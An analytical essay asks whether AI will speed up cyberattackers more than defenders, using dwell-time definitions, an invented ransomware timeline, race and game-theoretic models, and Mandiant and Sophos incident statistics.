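# Will AI speed up cyberattackers more than the defenders who must detect them?

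## What do dwell time, breakout time and detection time measure?

A network intrusion is an unauthorized entry into an organization's computer systems, usually to extort money or steal secrets. The intruder has to get in, find out what is there and reach the machines that matter before doing real damage. This takes time, during which the organization may notice the intruder and remove them. Security companies that investigate intrusions have timed these steps for more than a decade, and their yearly figures make up much of the public evidence on whether attackers or defenders are getting faster.

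An AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, can do some of an intruder's work, and similar software can sort through a defender's warnings. AI can therefore change how quickly each side works, and which side gains more depends on how much a few time intervals change. Dwell time is the most quoted of these intervals and the easiest to misread.

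### One intrusion, hour by hour

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be opened without a key, which the criminals offer to sell. Many ransomware groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the British security company Sophos' yearly review of its own casework, covers 661 intrusions. Investigators confirmed that files had been stolen in about half of the ransomware cases.

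The following intrusion is invented, but most of its time intervals come from measurements that security companies made in 2025 on different sets of victims. The victim is a manufacturer with 200 employees, which is fairly typical. Manufacturers were the largest group in the Sophos sample, and just over half of the organizations in it had 250 employees or fewer.

On Monday at 22:00, an attacker uses an employee's stolen password to log in to the company's VPN, the gateway through which employees connect from home. The gateway doesn't require a second proof of identity. This login is the initial access, the moment an intruder first gets into a victim's systems. The attacker has not broken or installed anything. Sophos traced two thirds of its cases to weaknesses such as stolen or guessed passwords, and only 16% to unpatched software flaws.

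At 22:29 the attacker uses the same account to connect to a file server. Spreading from the first compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement, and the 29 minutes since the login are the breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reports that 29 minutes was the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 and that the fastest breakout it saw took 27 seconds. Defenders care about this moment because locking one account is no longer enough, and they have to work out everywhere the attacker has been.

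At 01:24 on Tuesday the attacker tries to break into Active Directory, the Microsoft system that holds the accounts and permissions of a Windows network. Whoever controls it can log in as any user. In the Sophos cases, the median time between an attacker getting into the network and trying to break into Active Directory was 3.4 hours.

For the next three days the attacker looks for valuable files and backups, and deletes the backups. Deleting backups has become normal. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the annual review from Google's incident-response firm, found that ransomware groups were deliberately targeting backups and login systems so that victims could not recover without paying.

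At 04:50 on Friday, the attacker copies the company's files out (exfiltration), and at 06:00 the ransomware runs. Both happen outside working hours, as they usually do. In the Sophos cases, criminals launched 88% of the ransomware when offices were closed. At 06:42 a supervisor on the early shift finds a ransom note on her screen and phones the IT manager. By 11:00 he and hired specialists have shut the gateway, disabled the stolen accounts and unplugged the servers, so the attacker can do nothing more.

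| Measure | Starts at | Stops when | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | initial access | the attacker first moves laterally | 29 minutes |
| Time to impact | initial access | the attacker achieves the goal, such as data theft or encryption | 78 h 50 min (theft), 80 h (encryption) |
| Dwell time | initial access | anyone detects the intrusion, by any means | 80 h 42 min |
| Detection time | initial access | the defender recognizes the intrusion | 80 h 42 min |
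| Response time | detection | the attacker can do no further harm | 4 h 18 min |

Dwell time and detection time are equal here because the company and the world learned of the intrusion from the note at the same time. They differ when somebody else finds out first. If the police find the company's files on a criminal's server on day 10 and reach the right person at the company on day 12, the dwell time is ten days and the detection time is twelve. An alarm that nobody reads ends neither period. If a program had flagged the Monday login at 22:01 and the warning had sat in a queue until Friday, the company would still have taken until Friday to recognize the intrusion.

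Published figures do not all follow these definitions. SecurityWeek, reporting on Mandiant's numbers, describes dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present before detection. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts until the intruder is "detected and removed", which includes the response time and would make the dwell time in the example 85 hours. Definitions of time to impact also vary. Huntress' *For Ransomware, Time (to Ransom) is Money* measures it up to the moment the ransomware runs. It gives an average of almost 17 hours, with some groups taking a little over four, so the attacker in the example was slower than average.

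The start of a dwell time is harder to establish than the end, because investigators have to reconstruct the initial access afterwards from logs, which are often missing. In the Sophos cases, some firewalls kept logs for seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. An investigator who cannot see the first login has to date the intrusion from some later trace, so most errors probably make dwell times too short. Mandiant also found that 30% of ransomware intrusions in 2025 grew out of an earlier compromise, often one in which a different group had broken in and passed the access on. Dwell time can then be counted from either group's entry. The choice hardly matters if the handover takes seconds, but it changes the result by a month if the access sits on a criminal market for that long.

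### What defenders can and cannot see

In a larger organization, a security operations center would have been watching that Monday night. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organization MITRE, defines such a center as a team, mainly of security specialists, that works to prevent, detect, analyze, respond to and report on incidents. Its analysts watch the organization's alerts and handle the intrusions they find. Much of the job is collecting the right data and making sense of it in time.

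A large share of that data comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. A small program on each laptop and server records which programs start, who logs in and what the machine connects to. It sends the record to a central console and raises an alert when a pattern looks suspicious. Analysts can usually use the same software to cut a machine off from the network.

The attacker has many steps to get through without setting off such an alert. Red Canary, another security company, lists the stages that come before theft or encryption:

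- initial access
- reconnaissance, or looking around the network
- lateral movement
- privilege escalation, or gaining a more powerful account
- command and control, the channel through which the attacker steers from outside

Huntress counted an average of 18 actions before the ransomware ran, each a chance to notice the intruder. Intruders go unnoticed largely because their actions resemble ordinary work. According to Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*, ransomware groups relied most on Windows' remote desktop, its PowerShell scripting language and PsExec, a tool for running commands on another machine. Administrators use all of these every day. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the person using a normal tool is an intruder, and much of the detection time goes into that decision.

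Some devices never produce an alert. Organizations generally cannot install endpoint software on edge appliances, the VPN gateways, firewalls and routers where a network meets the internet, because these devices have little storage and no room for security tools. Standard endpoint software also doesn't work on many hypervisors, the software that lets one physical machine run many virtual ones, because they often have proprietary operating systems. Mandiant describes attackers who copy a server's virtual disk from the hypervisor and extract the Active Directory database from the copy. They never touch the server, so its monitoring program has nothing to record. Attackers can also encrypt the hypervisor's storage, which locks every server on the machine at once. Reading alerts faster, whether people or AI do it, does not help with an intruder who stays in such places, but collecting logs from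 the devices or monitoring the traffic through them might.

### How a dwell time ends

Dwell time can end when the victim notices the intruder, an outsider warns the victim, or the attacker announces the attack. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims found the evidence themselves 52% of the time, outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, victims most often learned of the intrusion from the attacker (44%), followed by their own discovery (41%) and outsiders (15%).

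So dwell time is whichever of these comes soonest:

dwell time = the smallest of (time until the victim notices, time until an outsider discovers the intrusion, time until the attacker announces the attack)

The attacker decides when to announce the attack, and a ransomware group does so as soon as it has locked the files, so the last term is roughly the group's time to impact. One number therefore combines the attacker's speed and the defender's, and nobody can tell from it alone which of them changed.

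A drop in dwell time can look like progress in a table of yearly medians whether attackers moved faster or defenders caught them sooner. If the manufacturer's attacker had worked at the pace Huntress measured and locked the files after 17 hours, the ransom note would have appeared at 15:00 on Tuesday. The dwell time would have dropped from more than 80 hours to 17 without the company doing anything better. If the attacker had kept to the slow timetable but an analyst had spotted the odd connection to the file server at 09:00 on Tuesday, the dwell time would have dropped to 11 hours, and the company would probably have kept its data.

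Sophos credits the three-day median dwell time in its latest cases to both attackers and defenders. When ransomware dwell times had earlier fallen from ten days to five, Sophos' John Shier argued in ITPro's *Shrinking cyber attack “dwell times” highlight growing war of attrition* that better defenses were pushing criminals to hurry. If he is right, the two causes are not independent. A rise in dwell time is just as hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes the latest increase in its global median, from 11 days to 14, largely to a greater number of long espionage cases.

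Ransom notes also make the slowest defenders look faster than they are. If a note arrives after three days, a company that would have taken six months to find the intruder itself is recorded at three days, though all we know is that it would have needed longer than that. Intrusions that are never discovered are not counted at all.

A defender succeeds if detection time plus response time is shorter than the attacker's time to impact. In the example, the attacker needed 78 hours 50 minutes to steal the data, and the company needed 85 hours to recognize the intrusion and end it. With the analyst's Tuesday discovery and the same response time, the company would have needed a little over 15 hours. The question about AI is whether it takes more time off the attacker's side or the defender's, and whether that is enough to change who finishes first. This is narrower than the question of the offense-defense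 balance, which compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. The two are related because either side can buy speed, but an attack can be quick and expensive or slow and cheap.

The total should include response time. Sophos describes a customer whose staff typed their passwords into a fake login page and approved the login prompts that followed. The attacker used the captured accounts to send more phishing messages from inside the company. The customer was slow to reset the passwords, so nearly a week later the attacker could still use a valid login session to send a third wave. The campaign affected more than a fifth of the employees, though Sophos' responders stopped it before it did serious damage.

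### Criminals and spies

All of this fits a criminal who wants a quick payoff. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), contrasts criminal groups that work for immediate impact with espionage groups that try to stay in place as long as they can. The median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases was 122 days, and it was the same for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. A spy never sends a ransom note, so the attacker's term drops out of the formula and the dwell time lasts until the victim or an outsider finds something. A long dwell time is a success for a spy, while extra days inside the network mostly add risk for a ransomware group.

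Time to impact is also harder to define for some spies, because their harm builds up day by day and they never reach their goal at a single moment. Some of the groups Kutscher describes stay on a router or VPN gateway and use its built-in tools to copy traffic as it passes, collecting passwords and documents without ever moving to an office computer. A defender who finds such a spy on day 60 still prevents any theft from day 61 on, while a defender who finds a ransomware group an hour after encryption has saved very little.

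The global median dwell time combines intrusions by criminals and spies. It would fall if AI made criminals faster and rise if AI made spies harder to find, and both changes would be bad for defenders.

Dwell time is hard to measure for the longest intrusions. In Mandiant's cases, intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden backdoor that spies plant on network appliances, lasted 393 days on average. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time anyone finds the backdoor, the record of how and when the intruder got in is usually gone.

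## When does a faster attacker beat a faster defender?

The idea that a defender must detect and stop an attack before the attacker finishes is older than ransomware gangs. Winn Schwartau made it the basis of *Time Based Security* (1999), a book for network managers, after setting out the formulas in a journal article, *Time-based security explained* (1998). His rule for a secure system is:

protection time > detection time + reaction time

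Protection time is how long the defenses hold off an attacker. For an intruder already inside, protection time corresponds to the time to impact, and reaction time corresponds to response time.

Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewelry store. The window gives no protection, because one hammer blow breaks it. The alarm goes off within a second and the police need about two minutes to arrive, so the thieves have 121 seconds to grab what they can. He then assumes that a network's defenses also give zero protection, since nobody can say how long they would hold. If software detects an attack in 10 seconds, and somebody gets the message two minutes later, takes five minutes to reach a keyboard and fixes the problem in two, the intruder has had 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Detection took 2% of that time. Schwartau adds that notifying the right person can take as long as 64 hours, from 17:00 on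 a Friday to 09:00 on a Monday.

Even perfect detection can be useless if the response is too slow. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own plane in February 2014 and told ground control he had done so. He landed in Geneva at 06:02 without a Swiss fighter escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not start work until 08:00 on weekdays.

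Farhang and Grossklags also looked for real values for the rule in a public database of disclosed breaches up to 2016. Of 1,795 incidents that involved hacking or malware, 150 had an exact discovery time and only five had an exact time for the data theft. Four of those five also had a discovery time precise enough to compare, and in all four the thieves took the data before the breach was discovered. Four cases are weak evidence, and companies are more likely to disclose a successful theft than one they stopped.

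### When neither side knows who is in control

Schwartau's rule describes a single break-in that ends. But a spy who loses access may come back next week with a new password, and a company may reset its systems without knowing whether anyone was there. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this situation as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can seize it at any moment, but neither can see who holds it until they make a move. Each move carries a fixed penalty, and a player's score is the share of time they hold the resource minus their penalties.

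Suppose a company rebuilds a server from a clean copy every 24 hours. An attacker who takes it over at a random moment keeps it for 12 hours on average. If a takeover costs as much as 13 hours of control are worth, the attacker loses on average and does best to stay away. If AI then halves the cost of a takeover, the company has to rebuild the server more often than every 13 hours to keep the attacker away. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, in general, a defender who moves fast enough makes the attacker drop out. Moving that fast is worthwhile for the defender only if its moves cost much less than the attacker's.

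If the defender rebuilds the server on a fixed schedule, an attacker who learns when the last rebuild happened can strike right after a rebuild and keep the server for almost the full 24 hours. Van Dijk and colleagues show that if the defender instead waits a random, exponentially distributed time between rebuilds, knowing when the last one happened no longer helps the attacker.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reaches a similar result for software flaws, which attackers and defenders race to find. Once the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates passes a threshold, the attacker's best choice is not to search. The threshold is higher when the target is more valuable or the attacker searches more productively, and AI could well raise the attacker's productivity. A defender can make up for slow discovery with fast repair. Better discovery may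 at first lead an active attacker to try harder, though the chance of a compromise does not rise.

These models describe when attacking is worthwhile, which is close to the question of the offense-defense balance, but they leave out the hours between getting in and doing damage. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the FlipIt game to insiders, lists among FlipIt's rules that no player can control only part of the resource. A real intruder usually starts with one account or laptop and has to gain further access from there.

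### A race between two random times

Some intrusions take an hour and others take weeks, so a useful model has to treat the times as random. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) does this for the time an attacker needs to break into one component, which depends on the component's known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models a fully staffed security operations center as a defender who acts at exponentially distributed intervals.

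The simplest race uses exponential times for both sides. Let the attacker's time to impact average A hours and the defender's detection time average D hours, both counted from initial access. An exponential time has no memory. An attacker who has been inside for a week is no more likely to finish in the next hour than one who has just arrived. Two formulas follow, and Sigman (2016), in *Review of the exponential distribution*, proves them:

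chance that the defender finishes first = A / (A + D)

average time until one side finishes = AD / (A + D)

This is because the attacker finishes at a rate of 1/A per hour and the defender at 1/D, for a combined rate of 1/A + 1/D. The defender's share of that total is A/(A + D).

This model is an illustration that nobody has fitted to real intrusions. It assumes that the two times are independent, that the defender responds instantly, that no outsider gives a warning, and that the victim learns of the attack at impact, for example from a ransom note. Under these assumptions, the second formula gives the average dwell time an investigator would record.

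| | A | D | Defender finishes first | Average dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 h | 10 h | 50% | 5 h |
| AI speeds up attackers more | 2.5 h | 5 h | 33% | 1.67 h |
| AI speeds up defenders more | 5 h | 2.5 h | 67% | 1.67 h |
| AI speeds up both equally | 3.33 h | 3.33 h | 50% | 1.67 h |

Average dwell time falls by two thirds in all three AI scenarios, but in 1,000 intrusions, attackers would reach their goal about 667 times in one scenario and 333 times in another.

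Splitting the dwell times by which side won doesn't help either. Sigman also proves that, in this model, the race lasts equally long on average whether defenders catch the intrusion or it ends in a ransom note, so a gap between the two groups wouldn't show which side is gaining.

If we also know how often each side wins, we can calculate D and A. D is the average dwell time divided by the defender's share of wins, and A is that time divided by the attacker's share. If the average dwell time is 1.67 hours and the defender wins a third of the time, D is 5 hours and A is 2.5. Someone could try this with real numbers, because Mandiant's yearly report gives the share of ransomware victims who learned of the intrusion from the attacker. The result would be rough, because published dwell times are usually medians rather than averages, and because a company that stops an intruder early has less reason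 to call in an incident-response firm, so the firms' cases probably undercount the defenders' wins.

An attack made of many steps should vary less in length than the exponential assumption implies. If the attacker always takes exactly A hours and only the defender's time is random, the defender wins 39% of the time when AI favors attackers and 86% when it favors defenders. The average dwell times are no longer identical, but at 1.97 and 2.16 hours they differ by only 12 minutes.

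The assumption that impact reveals the attack matters more. If a thief sends no ransom demand, the average dwell time is D, so the published figure would measure the defender's speed well but not the attacker's. A company might cut its dwell time from 5 hours to 2.5 and still lose its data nearly every time if thieves need only ten minutes.

The two times may also depend on each other. An attacker who hurries may set off more alerts, and one who notices the defenders responding may encrypt whatever is in reach. As for the real values of A and D, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that there is no common measure of how fast offense and defense operate, and that the incidents reported up to July 2026 do not establish an advantage for either.

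### Steps that nobody has automated

The race described so far assumes that defenders respond instantly once they detect an intrusion, which no company does. Suppose a defender needs 8 hours to detect an intrusion and then 2 hours to get a manager's approval to disconnect the affected servers. If AI makes detection ten times faster, it takes 48 minutes, and the total falls from 10 hours to 2.8, which is 3.6 times faster. Even instant detection would make the defender only five times faster, because the approval would still take 2 hours.

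The 2 hours matter much more if attackers speed up too. Suppose the attacker's time to impact and the defender's detection time are exponentially distributed, averaging 10 and 8 hours, and approval always takes 2 hours. To win, the defender has to detect the intruder before impact (a 56% chance) and then get approval before the attacker finishes (82%), which gives a 45% chance overall. If only detection gets ten times faster, the chance of winning rises to 76%. If the attacker also gets ten times faster, averaging one hour, it drops to about 8%. The chance of detecting the attack before impact is again 56%, but an attacker this fast will usually finish before the manager answers.

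A human step also limits how many intrusions a team can handle per hour. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) models attack and defense as chains of stages and measures throughput, the number of cases completed per hour. The stages' times add up, but throughput equals the capacity of the slowest stage. If software can sort 100 alerts an hour and the one manager on duty can approve four responses, the team can respond to only four intrusions an hour, however good the software is. Phetmanee proves that the balance shifts against the defender exactly when the attacker's throughput grows by a larger factor than the defender's. So an attacker whose slowest stage is work that AI can do will gain on a defender whose slowest stage is a person.

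The model assumes that people cannot work faster and that the two chains do not affect each other. The first assumption is probably too strict, since a manager who gets a clear summary of the evidence can decide sooner than one who gets a raw log. More detection can hurt defenders. Phetmanee shows that if the share of false alarms rises with the number of alerts, analysts who are already at capacity get through fewer real intrusions per hour.

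Human decisions can slow attackers down. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated cyber defense, cites a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six decision points. If a 10-hour attack includes five human decisions of 10 minutes each, and AI does everything else ten times faster, the attack takes 1 hour 45 minutes. That is 5.7 times faster, compared with 3.6 times for the defender above.

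Much of a criminal's human work also falls outside the race. Choosing a victim and buying a stolen password come before initial access, and haggling over the ransom comes after encryption. What is left in between is mostly judgment:

- which files are worth stealing
- whether to risk a step that might set off an alert
- when to start the encryption

Sophos' figures on ransomware outside working hours suggest that criminals often wait until the office is empty before encrypting files. They could stop waiting if defenders got faster. They also choose when the attack begins, so their operator can be awake for every decision while the victim's manager is asleep.

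According to *BlueSTAR*, defenders automated detection and many scripted responses long ago, but human analysts still decide which alerts are real and what to do about them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes moving this decision to before the attack. An accountable person approves in advance a class of actions that software may take on its own, such as cutting off a machine that is sending data out. The organization must be able to undo every action in the class quickly enough to tolerate a mistake. Any other action must wait for approval.

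In the example, this would remove the 2 hours and give the defender the full tenfold gain. But a false alarm would then disconnect a working machine, which would annoy an employee if the machine is a laptop and could stop production for a shift if it is a server that runs a production line. The servers a company would least like to disconnect by mistake are often the ones a ransomware group most wants to reach, so I expect slow approvals to last longest on those servers.

 

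### Ten steps, ten chances to be caught

Richard Bejtlich argues in a 2009 TaoSecurity blog post, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, that once an intruder is inside, the defender needs to notice only one sign of them to start a response. This is the reverse of the situation defenders often complain about, in which they must close every hole while an attacker needs only one.

Attacks with many steps seem to favor defenders, because each step is another chance to catch the attacker. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 10% chance of raising an alert that somebody acts on, the chance of at least one such alert is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With Huntress' average of 18 actions, it would be 85%.

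This assumes that the chances are independent, and they often aren't. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example about repeated automated security checks that carries over well. Suppose that in 47% of networks the attacker's whole route runs through devices that nobody monitors, and in the other 53% each step has a 19% chance of raising an alert. The average is still 10% per step, but the chance of catching a ten-step attack is now 46%, and it can't exceed 53% however many steps the attacker takes.

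An alert also has to come early enough. People who guard nuclear sites call this the principle of timely detection. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) defines a critical detection point, the last sensor on a thief's path that still leaves the guards enough time to arrive. Alarms after that point do not count. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory work backward from the thief's escape to find this point. In their example, the guards need 100 seconds and the thief spends the last 40 seconds crossing open ground and climbing the fence, so an alarm during those 40 seconds comes too late.

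The same calculation works for a network. In the table below, an attack has ten equal steps, each with an independent 10% chance of raising an alert when completed. The defender stops the attack if the response takes less time than the attacker needs to finish.

| Time per step | Whole attack | Response time | Alerts that come in time | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 10 h | 110 min | steps 1–8 | 57% |
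| 15 min | 2.5 h | 110 min | steps 1–2 | 19% |
| 6 min | 1 h | 110 min | none | 0% |
| 6 min | 1 h | 11 min | steps 1–8 | 57% |

The chance of an alert at some point is 65% in every row, so a company that tracked only how often it detected intruders would see no change while its chance of responding in time fell from 57% to zero. Guards who arrive in time must still overpower the thief, so the training course multiplies the probabilities of those two steps. By the same calculation, a security team that responds in time in 57% of attacks, and then finds every stolen account and infected machine in 80% of those, stops 46% of attacks.

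In the TaoSecurity post *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich conceded that intruders are harder to detect when they stay for less time and take less data, but he considered both good for defenders. That made sense when a short intrusion meant a small theft. An AI agent that does a week's work in an hour would be as hard to detect as any other intruder who stays an hour, but could do a week's worth of damage.

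The table also suggests that a defender should spend money on faster response against a quick attacker and on better detection against a slow one. The defender stops the attack with 15-minute steps 19% of the time. Doubling the chance of an alert at each step to 20% raises this to 36%, while halving the response time to 55 minutes raises it to 47%, because alerts from the first six steps now come in time. Against the attack with one-hour steps, halving the response time raises the defender's chance only from 57% to 61%, while doubling the chance of an alert raises it to 83%.

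## Have defenders been finding intruders sooner?

Mandiant has the longest public record of dwell time, which is how long intruders go unnoticed, with a median for every year since 2011. Among the intrusions it investigated, the median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 14 in 2025.

| Year | Median (days) | Year | Median (days) | Year | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
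| 2011 | 416 | 2016 | 99 | 2021 | 21 |
| 2012 | 243 | 2017 | 101 | 2022 | 16 |
| 2013 | 229 | 2018 | 78 | 2023 | 10 |
| 2014 | 205 | 2019 | 56 | 2024 | 11 |
| 2015 | 146 | 2020 | 24 | 2025 | 14 |

The figures up to 2019 come from FireEye Mandiant's *M-Trends 2020* (2020), published when the security company FireEye owned Mandiant. *M-Trends 2022* (Kutscher, 2022) gives the medians for 2020 and 2021. The medians for 2022, 2023 and 2024 come, respectively, from Google Cloud's *Mandiant Unveils M-Trends 2023 Report* (2023), *M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024) and *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025). Not all of these are calendar years, since 2019 runs from October 2018 to September 2019 and 2021 covers 15 months.

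Mandiant gives the size of its sample in hours of investigation, more than 450,000 for 2024 and more than 500,000 for 2025. Hours don't show how many intrusions each median is based on, so outsiders can't tell whether a change from 10 days to 11 is more than chance.

### Nearly all of the fall came before generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so generative AI could hardly have affected that year's median of 16 days. By then the median had already fallen by 400 days since 2011, and it has fallen by only two more since. Most of the decline also came before 2022 in proportional terms, with the median shrinking by a factor of 26 between 2011 and 2022 and by a factor of 1.1 between 2022 and 2025. Security products used older kinds of machine learning during the long fall, but Mandiant's figures do not isolate their effect.

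Mandiant said dwell time fell to 24 days in 2020 because companies had improved their detection and response and because ransomware had surged, according to Israel Defense's *Even now, it might take you weeks, at least*. Ransomware shortens dwell times because the criminals announce themselves. In the Asia-Pacific region in 2019, ransomware made up 18% of FireEye Mandiant's cases, and the company recorded their dwell time as zero days. The region's median fell from 204 days in 2018 to 54 in 2019, but without the ransomware cases it would have been 94. Ransomware therefore accounted for about 40 of the 150 days of apparent improvement.

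The pattern is similar in the Americas, where the median fell from 60 days in 2019 to 17 in 2020, when more than 27% of cases involved ransomware, according to Vumetric's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* (2021). FireEye Mandiant found that disruptive attacks such as ransomware accounted for 43% of the 2019 cases in the Americas that lasted 14 days or less. The victims' own detection accounted for 30% and quick warnings from outsiders for 27%.

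The longest intrusions did not get rarer between 2018 and 2019, the only two years for which FireEye Mandiant compares them. The median duration fell by 22 days, and the share of cases that lasted 30 days or less rose from 31% to 41%, but 12% lasted more than 700 days in both years.

### Who noticed the intruder

If defenders got better, it should show most clearly in the intrusions that victims found themselves. The next table compares the median dwell time for those cases with the median for cases where an outsider, such as the police or a security company, told the victim. It covers 2015 to 2025, except 2021 to 2023. The 2020 medians come from Vumetric, and the 59% for that year from Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*. The 2025 medians come from CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

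| Year | Victim found it (share of cases) | Median when victim found it | Median when outsider told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47% | 56 days | 320 days |
| 2016 | 53% | 80 days | 107 days |
| 2017 | 62% | 57.5 days | 186 days |
| 2018 | 59% | 50.5 days | 184 days |
| 2019 | 47% | 30 days | 141 days |
| 2020 | 59% | 12 days | 73 days |
| 2024 | 43% | 10 days | 26 days |
| 2025 | 52% | 9 days | 25 days |

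When victims found the intruder themselves, the median time to detection fell from 80 days in 2016 to 12 in 2020. This is the best evidence in the Mandiant data that defenders improved. Most of the improvement came before generative AI. The median was 13 days in 2022 and 9 in 2023 (TechTarget, 2024), and 9 again in 2025.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because faster attackers can lower the median time victims take to find intruders even if no company has improved. Suppose a company would have needed 30 days to find an intruder, but the ransom note arrives on day 5. That case drops out of the group that victims found themselves, leaving only the quicker discoveries.

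The share of intrusions that victims detect on their own, rather than learn about from others, has no steady trend. It was 6% in 2011, reached 62% in 2017, fell to 37% in 2022 and is now 52%. It dropped 12 points in 2019, but FireEye Mandiant doubted that companies had become worse at detection. The company suggested that security vendors and the police were sending more warnings, and that disclosure norms had changed. The shares are also not fully comparable over time. Mandiant now counts notices from the attacker separately (14% of cases in 2025). In the figures up to 2023, the shares found by victims and reported by outsiders add up to 100%, so a ransom note presumably counted as an outside notice.

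Outside warnings come late partly because they often concern old attacks. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2019, the median time to detect an intruder was 301 days when outsiders warned the victim and 23 days when the victim found the intruder. FireEye Mandiant noted that many of the cases with outside warnings were remnants of past attacks rather than active ones.

### The mix of attackers moves the median

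Median dwell time fell from 16 days to 10 in 2023, which Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) called "a significant improvement in global cybersecurity posture". The same announcement attributed the drop to ransomware, which had grown from 18% of cases to 23%. The median for ransomware cases also fell, from 9 days to 5, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024). In Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024), the blogger A.C. wrote that detection had "improved" because "the attacker helped a bit more".

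A rough calculation suggests that A.C. was about half right. It assumes that dwell times are exponentially distributed, as in the race between attacker and defender, both for ransomware and for all other intrusions. The overall median of 16 days in 2022 then implies a median of about 18 days for the other intrusions. If that stays at 18 while ransomware changes to 23% of cases with a 5-day median, the overall median falls to 13.4 days, which accounts for a little under half of the six-day drop. The rest has to come from other intrusions ending sooner, which fits the fall from 13 days to 9 in the cases that victims found themselves.

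Kutscher called the 10-day median "a big win", but he also reported that Mandiant's red teams, which test clients' networks by breaking into them with permission, needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. SecurityWeek (2024) concluded that attackers were still likely to succeed before anyone detected them.

In 2025 the mix shifted the other way, toward espionage. CSO Online reports that ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations that year. Espionage groups rose from 8% of threat clusters (sets of activity that Mandiant attributes to one actor) in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. The median dwell time was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT worker cases.

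The median stay can rise even if ransomware cases remain as short as ever, because a median depends only on how many cases lie on each side of it. If a spy who stays for 122 days replaces a criminal who stays for five, one case moves from the short side to the long side and the median goes up.

The same kind of calculation gives a rough size for the effect. If 8% of intrusions are espionage with a median of 122 days, and the rest have a median of just under 10, the overall median is 11 days, as in 2024. Doubling espionage to 16% raises the overall median to 12.4 days, which accounts for about half of the actual rise to 14. Long cases would have to reach about 23% of intrusions to explain all of it. That is possible, because North Korean IT workers may come on top of the espionage share, and a share of threat clusters isn't the same as a share of investigations.

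Mandiant's executive summary attributes the rise to the number of long espionage and IT-worker cases, while Kutscher wrote that it "likely reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". The first explanation is a change in the mix of cases Mandiant investigated, and the second would mean that similar intruders have become harder to find. Compared with 2024, slightly fewer intrusions were discovered within a week and more lasted between one week and six months, which fits either explanation.

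The overall median rose by three days even though the median for victims' own discoveries and the median for outside warnings each fell by one. This can happen because the overall median isn't an average of the two group medians. For example, if an outside warning that used to come after 8 days now comes after 20, it is still below the median of 25 for outside warnings, but it has moved from below the overall median to above it.

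None of this suggests that AI was the cause. Mandiant saw attackers use language models in 2025, including inside networks they had broken into, but it does not consider 2025 the year breaches became a direct result of AI.

### BRICKSTORM and the 90-day log

Intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor went undetected for an average of 393 days because the backdoor runs in the memory of network appliances, where endpoint software can't reach it, and routinely survives reboots and the usual cleanup after an intrusion. Attackers have also cleared system logs and disguised changes to files. The 393-day figure is a mean, so it isn't directly comparable to the 122-day median for espionage as a whole.

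With 90-day logs, a company that finds the backdoor on day 393 has no record of the first 303 days. It may be unable to tell which data the spies took, and Mandiant warns that the company may then have to assume the worst case and disclose that. Mandiant recommends keeping the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year. A full year of logs would still not cover the first four weeks of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

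### What other companies measure

Other incident-response firms report shorter dwell times than Mandiant. The median in Sophos' latest review, which covers 661 intrusions, was three days. The previous edition's median was two days, according to *Detection at dusk*, an article by the organizers of the Black Hat Middle East and Africa security conference. That edition combined cases where a company brought in Sophos after an attack (incident response) with cases where Sophos was already monitoring the customer's network (managed detection and response).

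| Sophos' 2025 edition | Ransomware | Other intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Called in after an attack | 4 days | 11.5 days |
| Already monitoring the network | 3 days | 1 day |

Among companies that called for help, ransomware intrusions were shorter than others because the ransom note revealed the attack, but among monitored customers they were longer. A likely reason is that the monitoring team stopped many intrusions on the first day, before anyone could tell whether they would lead to ransomware, and the ransomware cases were the ones it missed.

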